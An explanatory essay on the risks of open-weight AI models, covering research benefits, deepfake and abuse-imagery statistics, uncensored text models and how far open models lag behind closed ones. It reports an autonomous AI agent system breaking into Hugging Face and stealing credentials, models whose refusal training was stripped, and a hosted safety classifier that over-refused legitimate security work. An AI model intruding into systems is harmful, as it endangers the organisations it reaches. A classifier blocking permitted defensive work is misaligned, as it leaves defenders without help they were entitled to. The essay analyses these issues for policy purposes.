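Supporters of open weights can argue that releases are worthwhile because researchers learn from them how to make later models safer, even though nobody can patch every released copy. This argument is more convincing than a promise of patches. In 2021, for example, Stanford researchers used OpenAI's GPT-2 to demonstrate prefix-tuning, a way to adapt a model to a task while leaving most of its parameters unchanged. Other researchers have cited that work more than 4,000 times, according to Miller and colleagues. In 2025, researchers proposed patching toxic or biased models with a learned prefix, which relies on the same basic idea. This research did not fix existing copies of GPT-2, but it gave developers a possible way to repair newer models.

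The argument works only if a finding about one model holds for later ones. The transfer of attacks between models is some evidence that it often does. If an attack works on both an open model and a hosted one, they probably share a weakness. Attackers can therefore practise on the open model, but someone who studies it and finds the cause of the weakness could help to fix both.

Safety findings from small open-weight models may not hold for much larger models. *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model* (2025) found that scientists mostly use open-weight models, but that the median model built in 2024 was 26 times larger than the median model scientists adopted, up from 7.7 times in 2013. These figures cover all of science and include image models, so the gap in safety research may be different. Still, most of the models in Miller and colleagues' sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters.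 A defence that works on a model of that size may fail on a much larger one, and some dangerous abilities may not appear in small models.

Attackers also benefit sooner, because they can use a published weakness against existing copies the same day, while a defence may have to wait for the next model. Research cited by Lee and colleagues found that people on Hugging Face tend to switch whenever a better model comes out, so many ordinary users will move to that next model without needing a patch for the old one. Software projects seem to switch more slowly, judging by the flagged models still in their code.

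Much of this research could happen without a public release. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that would let auditors analyse a model's internals without copying its weights. Developers could also invite auditors to work on site, as the operators of nuclear facilities do with international inspectors. Either arrangement could let auditors examine activations and gradients and fine-tune the model. But developers would still decide who gets access, and they have commercial reasons to keep the number small.

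The value of a release depends on what researchers already have. If they can develop a general defence on a small model, the open-weight models already available may be enough, and releasing a far more capable one adds little to the research while giving attackers a better tool. If an important flaw appears only in highly capable models, researchers need access to one, though supervised access might be enough. The research argument is much stronger for having some open-weight models than for releasing the most capable ones.

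### A model that defenders can run themselves

Capable open-weight models can help defenders more directly, by doing work that hosted models refuse. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and stole several credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. To do this, they had to submit many real attack commands, and the safeguards on the hosted models they tried first blocked the requests. Fortune (2026) reported that those hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Fable 5 had returned about two weeks earlier, with the classifier that flagged harmless security work more often.

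Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would usually have expected, and the attack data and the credentials in it never left its systems. A fast exemption for verified security teams could have prevented the refusals, but staff would still have had to send that data to another company.

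The attack in this case didn't depend on open weights. According to Fortune, OpenAI said that a combination of its own models had driven the intrusion, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Hugging Face's business is built around open models, so it has an interest in telling this story, but it also wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. One incident can't show how often defenders need an unrestricted model, and an attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 just as easily.

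## What misuse has followed open-weight releases?

Hugging Face's staff used an open-weight model to examine attack code because they needed one that wouldn't refuse. Models that don't refuse also attract people who want to hurt others. People have used open image models to build tens of thousands of tools that imitate real people, and offenders who make child sexual abuse imagery prefer open models to hosted ones. Thousands of text models without safeguards are also available, but how much crime they add is much less clear.

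### What would have happened anyway?

The marginal risk of an open-weight release is the harm it adds beyond what people would have done anyway with hosted models, search engines and older tools. Suppose 5,000 people a year use a new open image model to make fake nude pictures, and 1,000 of them would otherwise have used photo-editing software. The release added 4,000 misusers rather than 5,000. A text model that describes a virus no better than Wikipedia does adds almost no risk, even if its answer looks alarming.

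*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into six steps for analysing one kind of misuse at a time and works through two examples.

| Step | Fake sexual images of real people | Automated search for software vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and online groups who target celebrities or people they know | Hackers, from individuals to states |
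| Describe the existing risk | Photo editors and face-swapping tools already worked, and one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 images | Attackers already had free automated tools |
| Describe the existing defences | Platforms can remove images, but the software is everywhere | Layered protection, bug bounties and the same search tools |
| Look for evidence of marginal risk | Users can adapt an open model to one person, and non-experts can then use it | No known case of attackers succeeding with an open model |
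| Judge how easy the new risk is to defend against | Hard, because the models run on a laptop or phone | Easier, because defenders can use AI too and know their own systems |
| State the assumptions | People will keep misusing models that are already out | Defenders will have the best tools and use them |

They concluded in February 2024 that the marginal risk was considerable for the images and low for the vulnerability search. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found that six had left out part of the analysis. The six weren't necessarily wrong, but none showed on its own that open models had increased the danger.

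*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison on release day doesn't establish how much harm will follow, because users can later fine-tune the model and weaken its protections further. It recommends agreeing in advance on what would trigger a new comparison.

The baseline for judging a new model's risk also shifts, because each release becomes part of it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI deliberately trained the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it wasn't substantially more dangerous than models people could already use. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call this sort of test a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*. Within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable open models without publishing comparable tests.

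### Deepfakes of real people

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a family of open image models, in 2022. Users soon began sharing modified versions that reproduce a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), an Oxford Internet Institute study, counted these versions on Civitai, a large website for sharing image models. By December 2024 the site listed 34,439 models that their makers had tagged "Celebrity". People had downloaded them 14.9 million times since November 2022, and makers uploaded almost 2,400 new ones in the final month.

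The researchers labelled 2,083 deepfake models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, and 96% of them depicted women. They found no sign that any of the people depicted had consented. Many weren't celebrities in the usual sense. More than 1,000 of the Civitai models had a tag referring to Instagram, and one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

Many of the 34,439 models could have other uses, so they can't all be counted as tools for sexual images. Makers tagged 14.5% of them "sexy" and far fewer with anything more explicit, though the site's rules gave makers a reason to hide a sexual purpose. The number of downloads also doesn't show how many images people made, because one download could lead to thousands of images or none, and one person could account for many downloads.

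The link to open weights is unusually clear, because these are downloadable modifications of downloadable models. The two model families that Hawkins and colleagues examined closely, Stable Diffusion and the newer Flux, are both open. The timing also fits, since uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. By December, deepfakes made up 44% of the Flux modifications of the most common type on Civitai.

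This is evidence that another open release can make a difference even when others already exist. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years, and a better model still seems to have increased the supply of deepfake tools. Some of the increase may have come from people remaking tools for the same celebrities to work with the new model, which would raise the number of tools without adding victims.

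Hosted models can cause this kind of harm too, as Grok did. But xAI could restrict Grok, while Stability AI can't restrict the copies of Stable Diffusion that people have downloaded.

Websites that share modified models have more control. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was no longer feasible to stop the spread of the basic image models, but that a crackdown on versions designed to make sexual images of real people was feasible and warranted. Civitai's record partly supports this view. The site forbids photorealistic depictions of minors, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model there designed to make them. Civitai also reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse imagery. But its rules about adults dealt mainly with the pictures on display, not with what a model could produce, and the celebrity models stayed up.

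Uploads were also concentrated among a few makers. One account had uploaded 975 of the celebrity models, while almost half of the 2,804 makers had uploaded just one. Banning the most active accounts would slow the supply of new models but wouldn't affect models people had already downloaded.

### Child sexual abuse imagery

*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls the arrival of open-source image models in 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change", because it let people misuse the technology even without technical skill. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, keeps the best running count.

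IWF analysts confirmed 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, including 3,443 videos, up from 13 videos in 2024 (IWF, *Harm without limits*, 2026). IWF (2026) then announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for that half-year and 4,512 for 2025. These counts exclude videos, so they aren't comparable with the 8,029.

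The overall total grew more slowly than the rise in videos suggests. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* counts 15,036 images and videos across 2024 and 2025, with about 7,000 in 2024 and 8,000 in 2025. That is growth of about 15%, while still images fell by about a third. IWF's analysts say that some offenders may have switched from making images to videos. The counts also depend on where the analysts search and what the public reports, so a rise can partly reflect better searching.

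The evidence about which tools these offenders choose is much stronger than it is for most crimes. The IWF calls open-source systems these offenders' "tool of choice" because the models run offline and nobody moderates them. Its analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn one another that the company could identify them if they used hosted models, including xAI's Grok Imagine. Some forums banned people who tried to use hosted models. In December 2025, one forum was offering 202 specialised models, some made to imitate known victims of abuse.

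But IWF can't say how much of the increase came from open models. Companies and researchers released several open-source video models in 2025, and IWF says only that they "may also have contributed" to the rise in videos. Its analysts can't see material that offenders keep on their own computers or share through encrypted networks, so the true number is higher than IWF's count.

| Evidence | Latest figure | Link to open models |
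|---|---|---|
| Deepfake models on Civitai | 34,439 models and 14.9 million downloads by December 2024 | Direct, but the number of images and victims is unknown |
| AI-made abuse material found by IWF | 8,029 images and videos in 2025, then 6,310 images in the first half of 2026 | Offenders prefer open models, but there is no breakdown by model |
| British children reporting suspected fakes of themselves | 420 reports in the first half of 2026, against 397 in all of 2025 | None established |

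The last row comes from CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026), which notes that some of the images may have been made with ordinary editing software. A classmate who wants a fake nude picture may use an app, and the child pictured cannot know what model the app runs on.

### Text models without safeguards

People who want a text model that never refuses can download one ready-made. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identifies 3,471 original models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026 whose makers had deliberately removed the refusal training. Other users had turned these into 8,164 smaller copies that run on home computers.

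Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, had earlier found 11,598 models without safeguards on Hugging Face. Their total is larger than 3,471 mainly because it includes both the compressed copies and models that never had safeguards. They tested a random sample of 84, and all of them gave harmful answers.

Lin and colleagues report that 25 of these models had more than a million downloads each, and that one, Mistral 7B, had over 19 million. Mistral 7B's developer released it without built-in moderation, but it is a popular general-purpose model, and most of the people who downloaded it were probably not looking for harmful answers. Its download count is therefore weak evidence of demand for models that somebody has stripped of safeguards.

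Stripped versions seem to appear soon after a release, though the evidence on timing is indirect. Özcan and colleagues wrote that hundreds had emerged since OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. 10a Labs found one maker who had covered 72 model families in 79 days, or about one a day. Some of those families had been out for a long time, so this pace doesn't show how soon a stripped version follows a new release.

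Makers had been publishing about 89 stripped models a month, and this rose to about 338 after somebody published a tool in November 2025 that automates the work. But the number of applications built on such models had started to climb months earlier, when the models became easier to download and run. Developers published about 30 of these applications a month on GitHub in mid-2024, and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Most users probably gain very little from a tenth stripped version of the same model, but they might gain a lot from one that runs with a single command.

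10a Labs found 1,643 applications and classed 25% of them as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The rest could have had legitimate or harmful uses, and the largest group were general chatbots. Like the jailbreaks on public forums, these figures show that people want unrestricted models and build things with them, but not how many victims there are.

Models taken down from Hugging Face may still be available on other sites. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so Hugging Face could in principle reduce the supply by acting against a few users. One of the three, responsible for 936 copies, has since disappeared from the site along with its models. But Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models in their collection had also spread to five other websites.

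### What do criminals use?

Companies that host models report the misuse they catch, and some of it is serious. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules. It said most of them were using AI to speed up familiar methods.

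Google's report from the same period included examples of both kinds of access. One experimental piece of malware sent requests to Google's hosted model, Gemini. Another, which Russian military hackers had used against Ukraine, got its commands from an open-weight model made by Alibaba. The malware reached that model through Hugging Face's servers instead of running it on the victim's computer, so a company could have seen the requests even though the model was open.

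Some criminals use stolen access to hosted models. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that it said had stolen customers' access keys and used them to make harmful images with OpenAI's models. A stolen key lets a criminal use a strong model under someone else's account, but the service still has a record of the requests and can cancel the key.

In independent research, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards on three underground forums, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two chatbots that criminals sell to one another. This shows that some criminals choose open models partly to save money. Their sample can't be used to estimate what share of criminals do so, because Lin and colleagues searched specifically for such listings.

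The choice between open and hosted models seems to depend on the crime. People who make child abuse imagery mostly use open models, because being identified would be disastrous for them. Casual users who wanted to digitally undress strangers used Grok, which was already available to them. Hackers have used open models, hosted models and stolen access. The best-documented attacks involve hosted models, but nobody has published figures showing which is most common.

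Part of the reason is that misuse of a hosted model is much easier to see. The developer has records of the requests, answers, account details and times. It can compare accounts that behave alike, suspend them and warn the targets. When somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer sees none of this. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies that run open models for customers could do some monitoring, but this wouldn't cover people who run the models themselves.

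Published cases could greatly understate open models' share of misuse. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that 100 criminals use hosted models and 300 use open ones. If hosting companies catch 40% of the first group and investigators learn about 2% of the second, the public record would contain 40 hosted cases and six open ones. Hosted models would then account for 87% of known cases, even though only a quarter of the criminals used them.

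Companies can miss misuse even when they can see everything their users do. Defensive security work can look just like an attack, as the Fable 5 dispute showed, and Kapoor and colleagues doubted that companies would reliably recognise attackers who were searching for vulnerabilities. A report of 40 disrupted networks therefore counts only the misuse that the company noticed.

### How far behind are open models?

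Language models weren't very good at automated vulnerability search when Kapoor and colleagues judged its marginal risk to be low. *SoK*, the review of AI in vulnerability research, reports that agents running on open-weight models can now find and confirm real vulnerabilities without human help. In October 2026, 94.5% of one such system's reports on a large codebase in active use were correct.

The review also measured how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

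| Comparison | Delay |
|---|---|
| Scores on twelve security benchmarks | About 8 months, with a range of 5.4 to 10.0 |
| Separate estimates from the UK AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | 4 to 7 months |
| Z.ai's GLM 5.3 compared with Claude Mythos Preview | 4 months |
| First documented use on real software, with most results correct | About 10 months |
| First documented use on real software, with expert accuracy | About 14 months |

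The delays in the last two rows are upper limits because they run until someone published a result with an open model, and people may have been able to do the same earlier. The comparison with Mythos Preview is the most striking because Anthropic had restricted that model. Four months after Anthropic's partners got access, anyone could download GLM 5.3. In Anthropic's own test on web browser vulnerabilities, GLM 5.3 produced a complete exploit in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, a difference too small to show that either model is better.

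This was only one benchmark, and a model can match another on one task while being weaker overall. Still, if the usual delay is around eight months, Commey's baseline assumption that sophisticated adversaries need about a year to find a substitute seems to overstate how long restriction delays them.

*SoK* concludes that restricting the best models delays the spread of these abilities "by months only". Whether eight months is enough depends on how quickly defenders can use them. In every year since 2016, software companies in the Zero Day Initiative, a long-running disclosure programme, have taken a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix. Large organisations can then take more than six months to update the programs on 90% of their employees' computers, which brings the total to more than nine months. A vulnerability that a partner found on its first day with a restricted model could therefore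 still be unpatched on many computers when a comparable open model arrived.

Some defenders are much faster. Google's Chrome developers fixed vulnerabilities credited to AI systems in a median of 16 to 26 days, and the browser updates itself. But many reports never lead to a fix. By November 2026, the maintainers of outside projects had fixed 25% of the 1,871 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had sent them after review by a security firm, and only 5% of the 3,216 it had sent directly. Some of these reports were recent, so the shares will probably rise, and others may have been minor or wrong. The low shares still suggest that part of the head start is wasted because maintainers can't keep up.

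A delay of a few months can still be worthwhile. If open models stay eight months behind restricted ones, defenders with early access get a head start each time a new restricted model comes out. But each time, defenders without early access are as far behind as the attackers.

More vulnerabilities are becoming public, but there is no sign yet that attacks are coming sooner. The CVE catalogue gained 89,749 entries from January to October 2026, more than twice as many as in the same months of 2025. Among vulnerabilities that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days of their catalogue entry, the median delay was between two and five days in every year from 2022 to 2026. *SoK* reports that attackers have certainly used AI agents, but no source yet attributes a measurable share of break-ins to those agents.

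That is mildly reassuring, but it measures speed, not the number of attacks or the damage they do. Defenders may have absorbed the extra work so far, or attackers may be slow to adopt the new tools. Or attackers may be using AI in ways that don't show up in a list of exploited software flaws, such as writing better scam messages.

### The advice to monitor instead of restrict

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency that advises the US president, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for danger but not restrict them yet. The report's chapter on weapons and cyberattacks, NTIA's *Public Safety*, shows how little evidence there was. NTIA judged that no model then available, open or closed, helped people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more than the internet already did. It called the added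 risk of cyberattacks from open models unclear and thought these models might just continue a long trend towards cheaper hacking tools.

The agency accepted that open releases can't be reversed or reliably protected, and noted that researchers had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. It also listed benefits, such as letting firms examine sensitive data without sending it to another company. Hugging Face later used GLM-5.2 for this purpose.

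For text models, the 2024 chapter's advice has held up fairly well so far. Open models became far better at hacking, much faster than its readers might have expected, but public records don't yet show the wave of attacks that would have justified stopping the releases. There is also a practical argument against restriction that was less obvious in 2024. Several of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies, and people all over the world could still download those if American releases were banned.

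For images, the advice came too late to offer a real choice. By July 2024, Stable Diffusion had been out for nearly two years, and Kapoor and colleagues had already described clear harm from open models. Governments could still restrict specialised models, the sites that share them and the apps built on them. In March 2026, for example, Britain was close to passing a law that would make it a crime to possess or supply an AI model designed to produce child abuse imagery, according to the IWF. Such a law can be enforced against a website or a seller without banning general-purpose image models.

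A policy of monitoring only works if somebody collects the right information. Two years later, IWF still gives no breakdown of abuse material by model, few vulnerability records name the tool that found the flaw, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* says that most evaluations still don't compare a new model systematically with what was already available. Investigators sometimes find the misused model on a suspect's computer or a reference to it in malware. If they routinely published which model it was, governments could compare the harm that followed different releases before deciding about the next one.
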